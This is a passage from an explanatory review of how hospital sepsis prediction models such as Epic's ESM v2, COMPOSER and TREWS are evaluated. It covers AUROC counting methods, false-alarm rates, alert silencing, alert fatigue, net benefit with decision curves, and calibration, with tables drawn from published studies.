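A model can avoid most of these problems by using only what a hospital records for everyone on arrival. Prasad and colleagues built two such models for emergency departments and tested them at four hospitals in one health system. The first used age, sex, vital signs and level of consciousness. The second added whether the patient had a major chronic illness and three yes-or-no questions:

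1. Did anyone report fatigue or an altered mental state?
2. Had someone documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived?
3. Did the patient have a local symptom, such as flank pain, together with a general sign of infection, such as fever?

| Model | AUROC at the four hospitals |
|---|---|
| qSOFA | 0.58–0.65 |
| Arrival data only | 0.74–0.79 |
| Arrival data, chronic illness and three questions | 0.78–0.83 |

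The second question reintroduces a clinician's suspicion, for example from a clinic that referred the patient. This is less of a problem here because the emergency doctor may not have seen the referral.

These AUROCs are lower than v2's at most sites, but the patients were harder to tell apart because everyone in the study had at least one abnormal sign or went to intensive care. At a low threshold, the second model caught 79% of cases on average, with a specificity of 67%. The researchers added extra septic patients to the sample, so the PPV of 52% would not apply in a real department. If 3% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 7%, or about 14 alerts for each true case. Prasad and colleagues suggest that such a model should prompt a lactate test or another check of vital signs, which seems a better use than prompting antibiotics. The questions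 also need testing in practice, because chart reviewers answered them rather than busy triage nurses.

Scoring patients at triage could save a limited but useful amount of time. In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, which covers more than a million visits, staff collected the first white cell count a median of 45 minutes after arrival. A triage score could therefore come at least that much earlier than one that waits for the blood count, as v2's does in the first hour. If a patient should get antibiotics within an hour, 45 minutes is most of the time available.

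### Can a late alert still help?

Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues by saying that the model works in practice. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals using the same model gave antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without using more of them. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, whose contributors ran a randomized comparison with about 600 patients, argues that these systems are meant to support clinicians' judgment and that validation studies may not capture this.

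An alert could still help after a doctor suspects sepsis, because testing often starts before treatment. In the Michigan data, the first order was for lactate in 47% of septic stays and for blood cultures in another 20%, so in about two-thirds of cases the doctor had started testing but had not yet ordered treatment. The result may come back during a shift change, or the antibiotic may wait in the pharmacy. An alert that reaches a second nurse or a pharmacist at that point could shorten the delay.

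Results conflict on whether sepsis models speed up treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics with the Epic model. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that automated surveillance can shorten the time to treatment, but that faster treatment does not necessarily improve patient outcomes.

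If a late alert is useful because it reminds staff to finish what a colleague has started, a hospital may not need a prediction. It could instead set a simple reminder for any patient who has a blood culture order but still no antibiotic 30 minutes later. Staff could check why the reminder appeared, and it would not interrupt them about patients nobody suspects of having an infection. To show that the model adds something, a hospital would have to compare it with a reminder like this, rather than with no alert.

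## How many false alarms does a continuously updated score produce?

ESM v2 gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and any of them can cross the alert threshold. Most studies evaluate the model on only one number per hospital stay, usually the highest score. This encounter-level evaluation measures how many of the patients whose score ever crossed the threshold had sepsis. A nurse who has just received an alert needs to know whether this patient is likely to develop sepsis soon. Prediction-level evaluation comes closer to measuring this because it checks, for every score, whether sepsis began within a set time, such as the next eight hours.

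The four-system study allows a rough estimate of the number of false alarms. At the thresholds Wong and colleagues used, 3% to 7% of scores not followed by sepsis within four hours were high enough to trigger an alert. A patient in hospital all day would trigger about three to seven false alarms. A ward with 30 such patients would get roughly 90 to 200 a day if the software reported every one. A ward whose patients have been there for days would get fewer, because alerts were most frequent just after admission.

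### How the counting method changes the AUROC

Take two invented patients and an alert threshold of 25. A woman develops sepsis 30 hours after admission, and her scores run as follows.

| Hours since admission | Her score | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 to 6 | 30 | 16 |
| 6 to 26 | 10 | 80 |
| 26 to 30 | 28 | 16 |

A man without sepsis goes home from the emergency department after five hours. He has 20 scores, none above 20.

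One common method compares the woman's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, which is 28, with the man's highest score from his whole stay, which is 20. Her score is higher, so the pair raises the AUROC, and the method counts one correct alert and no false alarms. It leaves out her 16 scores of 30 on the first day, although each could have sent a nurse to her bedside a day too early.

If the man stays for five days, he has 480 scores, all below 20 except for a 35 after a session of physiotherapy. His highest score is now higher than her 28, so the pair lowers the AUROC even though the model works exactly as before.

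Prediction-level evaluation keeps all 120 of the woman's scores. Of the 32 in her last eight hours, 16 are correct alerts and 16 are misses. Of the 88 before that, 16 are false alarms. The AUROC also compares her late scores with her earlier ones, so the model has the harder task of identifying when a patient is about to become septic as well as which patient it will be.

The encounter-level method can therefore make a model look better or worse, depending on how long patients without sepsis stay. In the Boston-area study by Tuttle and colleagues, these patients stayed a median of 4.7 hours, long enough for only about 19 scores, so the method probably made the model look better. In intensive care, it can make a model look worse. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) applied a neural network trained on US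 patients to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. The researchers then paired each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and cut the first patient's record at the hour when the second became septic. This raised the encounter-level AUROC by 0.08, because patients without sepsis no longer had extra days in which to reach a high score by chance.

Another remedy is to give both groups equally long windows. Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021), in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, sampled up to 1,000 random windows from the record of each patient who had no emergency and counted how many contained an alarm. Each window was as long as the prediction horizon. They studied a general warning score and cardiac or respiratory emergencies, but the method would work for sepsis too.

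Encounter-level studies also differ in how early an alert can come and still count as correct. Wong and colleagues counted the first score above the threshold at any time before sepsis, so the woman's alert at hour 2 would count as correct, with a lead time of 28 hours. This rule helps explain why a quarter of the lead times at Oregon were longer than 81 hours. An alert more than three days before sepsis may well have been a response to some other illness.

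### Six false alerts or 24

Tuttle and colleagues graded the same scores both ways, using 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine while v2 was running silently. For the prediction-level analysis, they started two hours after admission. Each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

| | Encounter level | Prediction level |
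|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The figure of 24 false alerts counts hourly checks, and staff would not necessarily get a message for each one. A patient whose score stays high for five hours adds at least five to the count. The encounter-level figure of six can be too low, because it counts that patient once however often the alert fires. The number of messages staff would get depends on how the hospital handles repeat alerts.

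The AUROC of 0.62 is much lower than other prediction-level results for v2, including those that Dutta and colleagues found at Mass General Brigham.

| Study | Local training | Time horizon | Encounter-level AUROC | Prediction-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 8 hours | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 8 hours | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 4 hours | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 |
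| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 12 hours | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 |

Local training seems to explain little of the difference. Tufts used the model as Epic supplied it, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that refitting it to their patients would improve it. But if the model suited Tufts badly, its encounter-level AUROC should also have been low, and 0.86 is in the middle of the range for the locally trained versions. The time horizon explains even less, since moving from 4 to 12 hours in the four-system study changed the AUROC by no more than 0.02 at any site.

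The averaging probably matters more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. The other two studies appear to have pooled all scores. Pooling raises a model's AUROC when sepsis and high scores are both more common early in the stay, as they were at Tufts. There, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and 13.6% of scores reached the threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later.

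A rule that ignored differences between patients shows how large this effect can be. It could give everyone a high score for the first 12 hours and a low score afterwards. If 72% of the scores followed by sepsis came from those 12 hours, but only 30% of the other scores did, the rule's pooled AUROC would be (0.72 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.71. Its AUROC within any single hour would be 0.5, because all patients would have the same score.

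Both approaches are valid. Early hours are riskier, and a model should take that into account, but staff already know when a patient arrived. The hourly average measures what the score adds to that knowledge. It is also less stable, because only 290 of the 1,049 sepsis cases began after the first 12 hours, and the researchers divided those 290 among separate calculations covering three days. Running both calculations on one hospital's data would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

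### When silencing hides the useful alert

Hospitals commonly silence a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues modeled eight hours of silence, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute this to early false alerts in patients who later develop sepsis. A third invented patient shows how this can happen.

| Time | Event | Alert |
|---|---|---|
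| Midnight | The score briefly reaches 26 | Fires, and starts eight hours of silence |
| 3:00 | The patient worsens and the score rises to 40 | Silenced |
| 8:00 | The silence ends with the score still at 40 | Fires |
| 8:30 | Sepsis begins | |

The midnight alert counts as false because sepsis began eight and a half hours later. Without the silence, the 3:00 alert would have given staff five and a half hours' warning instead of half an hour.

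Some of v2's fall to 0.53 with silencing may come from how the analysis treats silent hours, so the figure does not show that silencing makes the model no better than a coin toss. If an alert fires correctly six hours before sepsis, the silence that follows does no harm, because staff already know. An hourly analysis that treats silent hours as low scores would still count those hours as errors.

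Shashikumar and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER under more lenient rules, accepting any alarm from 4 to 48 hours before sepsis. They reported AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.95, even though they silenced the model for six hours after each alarm. The midnight alert would have been correct under that time window. Whether it should count as correct is a clinical question, because a doctor who examined the patient at midnight might have found nothing to treat.

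Silencing alarms reduces interruptions. At a threshold that caught 80% of cases, the model in Do and colleagues' study produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, and four hours of silence cut this to 0.14. For 20 such patients, alarms would drop from 11 an hour to about three. The rate for septic patients fell by about the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18, so the remaining alarms were no more likely to be right. Wong and colleagues also found that eight hours of silence led to far fewer alerts, but the PPV was still low.

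A hospital could reduce the risk by letting a large rise in the score trigger an alert even while alerts are silenced. In the example, a jump from 26 to 40 would then have triggered an alert at 3:00.

### Which number needed to evaluate?

The number needed to evaluate (NNE) for the same model at the same hospital can be 4 or 60. The table gives it for the four health systems at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases per stay. (The last row is the inverse of the encounter-level PPV.)

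| What counts as a correct alert | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis within 4 hours of the score | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Sepsis within 12 hours of the score | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis later in the stay, counting every score | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Sepsis later in the stay, counting each patient once | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The NNE falls as the horizon lengthens because more of the same high scores are followed by sepsis within it, but accuracy by other measures gets worse. At Michigan, the share of pre-sepsis scores above the threshold dropped from 25% with a four-hour horizon to 19% over the whole stay, since a longer horizon includes scores from times when the patient may not yet have been ill. At Emory, lengthening the horizon from 4 to 12 hours made little difference, probably because half of the septic patients there met the definition within four hours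 of arriving and had no earlier scores to add.

A hospital should choose the row that fits its planned response. If an alert calls a doctor to the bedside at once, the four-hour figures apply, and at most sites they look discouraging. If it prompts a nurse to repeat the vital signs and watch the patient for the rest of a shift, the 12-hour figures fit better. Wong and colleagues suggest using the whole-stay figures for decisions made once per patient, such as adding someone to a sepsis watchlist.

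The upper three rows count scores, so they overstate the number of bedside visits. Sixty-nine high scores could come from a few patients who each spent several hours above the threshold. A team that visits each flagged patient once would find one sepsis case in every four to eight visits, but some of those visits would happen days before sepsis began.

### Designs that reduce alarms

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to compute the score less often. Gadhoumi and colleagues compared a general warning score that updated with every new measurement with one that updated every two hours, using the worst readings from that period. False alarms fell from 0.19 to 0.08 per patient-hour, while sensitivity stayed at about 80%. However, the less frequent updates can delay an alarm by up to two hours, which matters more for sepsis in an emergency department than for a patient on a long stay.

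A hospital can also wait for repeated high scores before alerting staff. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network, developed at Siemens, that issues a "warning" whenever its hourly estimate passes 50%. Staff get an alert only after three warnings within five hours. Compared with alerting at the first warning, this raised specificity from 80% to 97% and lowered sensitivity from 93% to 88%. The median first warning came six hours before sepsis, and the median alert came four hours before.

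The researchers report a false-alarm ratio of 3.18%, but half of the patients in that test had sepsis. In a second test, where 7% of patients had sepsis, 30% of the alerts were false. That is still far lower than if the system had alerted at the first warning, when roughly 73% of alerts would have been false (calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity). The researchers appear to have chosen the three-in-five rule using the same patients on whom they reported its accuracy, so another hospital should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

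COMPOSER's "indeterminate" option also cuts alarms. The model compares each patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients, and gives no score if the data are not close enough to either. In intensive care, it withheld about a quarter of scores when sepsis was not approaching and about 13% shortly before sepsis. Few septic patients had every score withheld (a median of 1.1% across the test groups).

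At a hospital that had not supplied training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Positive predictive value was similar, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the ordinary network, which suggests that COMPOSER mostly sent fewer alarms, both true and false.

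Shashikumar and colleagues also compared COMPOSER with ESM v1 at the hospital where they developed COMPOSER. In intensive care, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the false alarm rates were almost equal (0.047 and 0.050 per patient-hour), and ESM v1 had the higher PPV, 36% against 21%. About half of COMPOSER's false alarms were for patients who had an infection without organ damage, needed a ventilator or were seriously ill in some other way, so a visit may still have been worthwhile. The researchers acknowledge that it is less clear what a nurse should do with an "indeterminate" result.

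Henry and colleagues report that TREWS, which alerts only after a patient shows a sign of organ dysfunction, produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals, or about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. That share is high for a background alert, partly because TREWS does not alert until the patient is visibly ill.

### Nurse screening before escalation

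Staff can also filter alerts. At Ochsner Health in Louisiana, nurses who received an alert from the Epic model answered three questions: whether the symptoms suggested infection, whether at least two listed signs were present, and whether the patient had organ dysfunction that a chronic condition did not explain. If all three answers were yes, the nurse was prompted to order a lactate test and start a shared treatment timer. *Alert to Action* reports the results from 14 facilities over six months in 2022.

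| Stage | Patients or screenings |
|---|---|
| Screenings started | 1,959 |
| Yes to all three questions | 237 |
| Already receiving appropriate care | 182 |
| Treatment protocol started | 39 |

The questions removed 88% of the alerts, leaving 237 patients with three yeses. Most of them were already under treatment, and 39 (16.5%) began a new treatment protocol. Ochsner compares that 16.5% with the 8.4% to 12.1% rate of action on its alerts in general, but the 39 patients represent only about 2% of all the screenings.

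The counts don't show how many of the patients whom nurses screened out later developed sepsis. A single "no" also stopped the alerts for 24 hours, so a patient who looked well in the morning could become septic overnight without another alert.

Screening can even add alarms if the software is awkward to use. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, a 2024 study of a children's intensive care unit at the University of Michigan, found that sepsis alerts fired more than twice as often as desirable, many of them after staff had already identified the sepsis. Some alerts recurred because the nurse had not completed the second screen exactly as the software required. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts.

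Sendak and colleagues explain that Duke had rapid response nurses screen Sepsis Watch's results because an earlier system had left frontline staff tired of alerts. This moves the work of checking away from frontline staff but does not reduce it, and a hospital has to pay for the nurses.

### What researchers have measured about alert fatigue

Alert fatigue usually means that staff respond less because they get too many alerts. One explanation is that they lack the time and attention to separate useful alerts from useless ones, in which case a hospital should send fewer. The other is that they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times, in which case changing its appearance might help.

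Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using records of almost 1.3 million reminders, about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening, shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

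Responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which counts against the second explanation. But the researchers cite another study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York study is observational, and a vaccine reminder is much less urgent than a sepsis alert. Still, the finding about repeats supports silencing, which removes them.

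The evidence on sepsis alerts is thinner. v1's alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic, but the researchers who counted them did not measure alert fatigue (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The 13% acknowledgment rate for Epic alerts in 2023 appears to come from Yale, where the model produced more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of that year, or about 460 a day. These figures come from AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, and AgileMD sells the score that Yale adopted in place of Epic's.

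COMPOSER's alerts in San Diego were much rarer. Boussina and colleagues counted 235 a month across two emergency departments, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses kept answering nearly all of them over five months. The contrast with Yale is consistent with the idea that more alerts cause more fatigue, but the two systems also differed in who got the alert, what it displayed and how staff could answer. To isolate the effect of alert volume, a hospital would have to vary the number of alerts while keeping everything else the same.

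## How can clinical usefulness be measured?

A hospital that gets six false alerts for each true one still has to decide whether the true alerts justify the false ones. Net benefit, the most common measure of usefulness in studies of medical prediction models, weighs the good of the true alerts against the harm of the false ones in a single number.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is a model's average sensitivity across all false alarm rates, from 0% to 100%. Half of that range corresponds to cut-offs that no ward would use, because they would flag more than half of the patients without sepsis. A model's AUROC can therefore rise without the model getting any better at the cut-offs a ward might use.

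AUROC also doesn't reflect how serious each type of error is. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They reject the common complaint that AUROC is misleading for rare conditions, because they think it properly measures how well a model ranks patients. But they don't think good ranking is enough to justify using a model.

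### Net benefit

The calculation starts by asking clinicians for the lowest risk of sepsis at which they would want to act. Call this risk p. A doctor who would act at 10% is willing to act on ten patients to reach one who has sepsis, and so accepts nine unnecessary actions for each useful one. For that doctor, a false alert does a ninth as much harm as a true alert does good. In general, the weight on each false alert is p ÷ (1 − p), which gives:

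Net benefit = (true alerts ÷ n) − (false alerts ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients. The model in the 1,000-stay example flags 18 patients with sepsis and 97 without. At p = 10%, its net benefit is 0.018 − 0.097 × 1/9, or about +0.007, which is equivalent to finding seven septic patients per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. At p = 20%, its net benefit is 0.018 − 0.097 × 1/4, or about −0.006, so the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off.

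A fixed alert rule breaks even when p equals its PPV, which is 16% in the example. If 16% of flagged patients have sepsis, the alerts are worth having for a doctor who would act at any risk above 10%, but not for one who would act only at a risk of at least 20%.

This makes it easy to compare hospitals. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, v2's PPV was 13% at Michigan and 26% at Oregon when it caught 60% of cases. A clinician with a p of 20% would want the alerts in Oregon but not in Michigan. The break-even point depends on what counts as a true alert. At Michigan, only 1 in 69 high scores came within four hours of sepsis, so the break-even p by that count is about 1.4%.

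The right p depends on what staff are expected to do after an alert. Repeating a set of vital signs takes a few minutes, so a p of 5% or less may be reasonable. Broad-spectrum antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistance, so p should be higher for alerts that prompt their use. Clinicians in the 2023 study of antibiotic decisions wanted at least a 55% probability of infection before starting treatment. Infection is more common than sepsis, so that figure doesn't convert directly into a value of p, but it suggests that an alert with a PPV of 16% is not a sufficient reason to start antibiotics.

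### Acting on everyone or on no one

A positive net benefit shows that the alerts are better than doing nothing. They should also be better than acting on every patient, which for sepsis might mean a nurse screening the whole ward by hand each shift. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 stays for the same example.

| p | False alerts accepted per true alert | Act on the model's alerts | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
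|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | +17 | +20 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | +13 | −21 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | +7 | −78 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −6 | −213 | 0 |

At p = 1%, acting on everyone is the best policy. The 885 patients the model does not flag include 12 with sepsis, a risk of 1.4%, so someone willing to act at a 1% risk would want to act on them too. The model is the best choice only when p is between 1.4% and 16%.

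A decision curve plots these net benefits over a range of p. The cut-off usually equals p, so at p = 5% the model flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. The important feature of the curve is the gap in net benefit between the model and the better of the two simple policies.

A model can have a high net benefit yet add little over treating everyone, as an example from cancer care shows. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant, in 894 women who had surgery. Its AUROC was 0.91. At a risk threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.49, which is the share of women whose tumors were malignant. But giving every woman the more extensive operation would have had a net benefit of 0.43, so the model added only about 0.014.

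### Decision curves for ESM v2

Dutta and colleagues drew decision curves for v2 at Mass General Brigham under all three definitions of sepsis. The model had a net benefit only at low values of p, where false alarms carry little weight.

The accuracy figures for v2 show roughly how low a clinician's threshold for acting must be for the model to help. At a score cut-off of 9, v2 flagged 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases and 19% of the other patients. Its net benefit per 1,000 encounters was therefore +14 for a clinician who would act on a 5% probability of sepsis, +3 at 10% and −23 at 20%. A higher cut-off helps the clinician with the 20% threshold a little. When v2 caught 60% of cases, its PPV was 20%, which would give that clinician a net benefit of zero. Since the PPV never rose above 50%, no cut-off could benefit a clinician who wants sepsis to be more likely than not before acting.

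Alerts from v2 could still be worthwhile at Mass General Brigham if they send a nurse to look at the patient, but probably not if they trigger a full set of sepsis treatments.

The curves were higher for Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 than for ASE. Dutta and colleagues used standardized net benefit, which divides net benefit by the share of patients with sepsis. The maximum is therefore always 1, which makes it easier to compare definitions that identify different numbers of cases. Some decision scientists object to standardizing because finding half the cases of a rare condition helps fewer people than finding half the cases of a common one.

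### Why calibration matters for decisions

A doctor with a p of 10% would naturally set the alert to fire at a predicted risk of 10%. This works only if the predicted risks are accurate. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a risk of 15%, but only 5 of them have sepsis. The alert fires for all 100, and its net benefit is 5 − 95/9, or about −6 patients, so the alert can do harm even if the model ranks patients correctly by risk.

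A hospital can't set ESM v2's alerts this way, because its scores are not probabilities. When Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between score and observed risk was 0.05 for Sepsis-3, 0.06 for ASE and 0.07 for SEP-1. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis under Sepsis-3, so the average gap of five percentage points was larger than the average risk, and many of the scores must have been too high to serve as probabilities.

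If a model's scores don't match observed risks, a hospital has two options. It can use its own silent run to calculate net benefit at every cut-off and pick the best one, without treating the scores as risks. Or it can recalibrate the model by fitting a small regression that converts scores into observed risks. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, whose predictions had been too low. Recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged but can improve decisions based on the scores.

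### What the Lancet guidance recommends

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version of this guidance in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Coauthor Karandeep Singh had worked on the 2021 test of v1 at Michigan. The guidance assesses 32 performance measures against two requirements.

The first requirement is that a measure be "proper", meaning that the correct probabilities are expected to score at least as well as any other predictions. The second is that it either describe only statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both requirements and 14 met one. The F1 score, a popular combination of sensitivity and PPV, met neither.

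An improper measure can lead researchers to choose the worse version of a model. Recalibrating ADNEX brought its predictions closer to the truth, but most of the summary measures based on counting correct classifications got markedly worse, so a researcher who relied on them would have kept the original version.

The guidance recommends that every study report four things:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
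- net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition

Researchers may also report sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value as descriptive measures. The guidance advises against using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), partly because it ignores patients whom the model correctly does not flag.

A common way to choose a cut-off is to look for the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, as Dutta and colleagues did to get their cut-off of 9. According to Van Calster and colleagues, maximizing the sum of the two amounts to setting p equal to the share of patients with the condition. When that share is 2.9%, this means accepting 33 false alarms for each true one, which few hospitals would knowingly choose. A target such as "catch at least 80% of cases" has a similar problem, because it implies a different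 p at each hospital.

### Clinicians disagree about p

The most obvious objection to net benefit is that nobody knows the right p. It can vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system, and a short-staffed unit may need a higher p than a well-staffed one. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries what p they would use for ovarian surgery, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

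Decision curves partly address disagreement about p, because people who prefer different values can read the same curve at different points. ADNEX beat both simple policies over the whole range from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians didn't have to agree on p. But sepsis models have PPVs between about 10% and 25%, which puts their break-even points in the middle of the range that clinicians might reasonably choose. Whether their alerts are worth having therefore depends on the p chosen.

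### A score that rewards good timing

An alert counts the same toward net benefit whether it comes ten minutes or ten hours before sepsis. The 2019 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a competition, used a score that depends on timing. Teams built algorithms with 40,336 intensive care records from two hospital systems, and the organizers tested the algorithms on 24,819 hidden records, including some from a third system (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020, *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*).

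For every hour of every stay, each algorithm had to predict either sepsis or no sepsis, and it gained or lost points accordingly.

| Time of the prediction | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before sepsis | Slight penalty | No penalty |
| 12 to 6 hours before | Reward, highest at 6 hours | No penalty |
| 6 hours before to 3 hours after | Reward, smaller than at 6 hours before | Growing penalty |
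| Any time, in a patient who never has sepsis | Slight penalty | Neither |

The organizers added up the points and rescaled the total:

Score = (total − total with no alarms) ÷ (best possible total − total with no alarms)

A perfect algorithm gets 1, and one that never raises an alarm gets 0. A negative score means that silence would have been better.

The organizers chose the weights themselves, to reflect what they called the broad clinical realities of sepsis. PhysioNet's *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (2019) explains that they penalized very early alarms because these use up limited hospital resources. Reyna and colleagues say a hospital can substitute its own weights and times. Unlike the weight in net benefit, the published weights don't come from asking clinicians when they would act.

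The algorithms scored well below 1. *Early prediction of sepsis using gradient boosting decision trees* reports 0.332 for the entry that finished sixth out of 78.

AUROC was a poor guide to this score at a hospital system that had supplied no training data. At the two systems that had supplied it, algorithms with a higher AUROC tended to get a higher score (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84), but at the third the correlation was 0.05. The algorithms with the best AUROCs at the first two systems mostly had the best AUROCs at the third as well, but their scores there were unrelated to their scores at the first two. Most likely, the algorithms could still rank patients at the third system, but their cut-offs no longer suited it. A hospital that bought the algorithm with the highest AUROC would still have had to find a new cut-off.

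The score also has a weakness because it penalizes every hour of a false alarm. A ten-hour false alarm therefore lowers the score ten times as much as a one-hour false alarm, even if a nurse checks the patient only once.

### Staff time, and patients whom staff would check anyway

Net benefit also assumes that staff act on every alert and would have done nothing without it. If staff ignore alerts at random, they miss true and false ones in the same proportion, so net benefit shrinks but doesn't change sign. Alerts about patients already being treated are a bigger problem. If 15 of the 18 septic patients in the example were already on antibiotics, net benefit at p = 10% would fall from +7 to −8 per 1,000 stays, and the break-even point would drop from 16% to 3%.

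Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* that a risk model affects patients only through people's decisions. They also found that two neural networks with the same training data, inputs and target agreed on only 52% of the patients in the riskiest 5%. Replacing one model with another can therefore send staff to different patients, even when both are built for the same job.

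Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, measure how many patients with sepsis get a timely check. Their measure accounts for the fact that staff have time for only some checks, don't respond to every alert, and check some patients without an alert.

Their simplest example has 100 patients with risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a model that ranks them perfectly. Without an alert, each patient has a 10% chance that someone asks for a check. An alert raises this to 60%. Staff have time for 20 checks and take requests in no particular order. (The last column follows from the example's figures.)

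| Patients flagged | Requests without an alert | Requests after an alert | Total requests | Septic patients checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Riskiest 20 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Riskiest 30 | 7 | 18 | 25 | 14.2 |
| Riskiest 40 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 14.0 |

Flagging only the riskiest 10 patients wastes a quarter of the staff's time. Flagging 20 fills every slot, but 8 of the 20 checks go to unflagged patients, whose average risk is only 40%. Flagging 30 produces more requests than slots, and high-risk patients take some of the places that would have gone to low-risk ones. Flagging more than 30 doesn't help because the additional patients are too low-risk. Going from 20 to 30 gains very little here, and the large loss comes from flagging too few.

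In this version, an alert adds the same amount to every patient's chance of a check, so it always makes sense to start at the top of the ranking. That changes if staff would check the sickest patients anyway. Take two invented groups:

| | Risk of sepsis | Checked without an alert | Checked with an alert | Extra septic patients checked per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly very ill | 60% | 95% | 100% | 3 |
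| Less obviously ill | 20% | 10% | 60% | 10 |

The first group has three times the risk, yet alerts on the second group find three times as many additional cases. Chan and colleagues work out a rule only for the opposite situation, where alerts make more difference for high-risk patients. They expect the choice of cut-off to matter even more when alerts make less difference for high-risk patients.

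The researchers then ran simulations with data from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, where a physician assistant covers about 200 patients per shift and can check only some of them. Fixed cut-offs that flagged the riskiest 20% or 40% of patients missed up to 40% of the cases that the best cut-off would have found.

For ESM v2, the best policy was to flag about 16 of the 200 patients when time was short. When there was time for more than about 28 checks, it was best to flag just enough patients to fill the available slots, which by the paper's formula means 80 patients for 60 checks.

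The simulations also show that choosing a model by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice. ESM v2 had an AUROC of 0.826, and a model that the researchers trained themselves had 0.806. When the physician assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks per shift, the researchers' model found 13% more cases on average, and up to 22.8% more. It was more accurate at the very top of the ranking, while ESM v2's advantage was at cut-offs that such a busy hospital would never use.

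Most of the crowding disappears if staff work through a list in order of risk instead of taking requests as they come. If they always take the patient with the highest score next, the hospital can put every patient on the list.

These results depend on the 10% and 60% chances of a check, which are a clinician's estimates, not measurements. The 60% also stays the same however many patients the hospital flags, which is hard to reconcile with the New York evidence on alert fatigue. If staff respond less as alerts become more common, flagging 80 of 200 patients would produce fewer than 60 checks, and some of the missed checks would be on the patients at highest risk.

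## What do clinicians want from a sepsis score?

An alert can have a positive net benefit even if no doctor wants it, for instance because it keeps interrupting more urgent work. Clinical desirability is how much clinicians would want a given score in their work, considering what it tells them and when and how it does so. Researchers have to ask clinicians about this because they can't compute it from old records.

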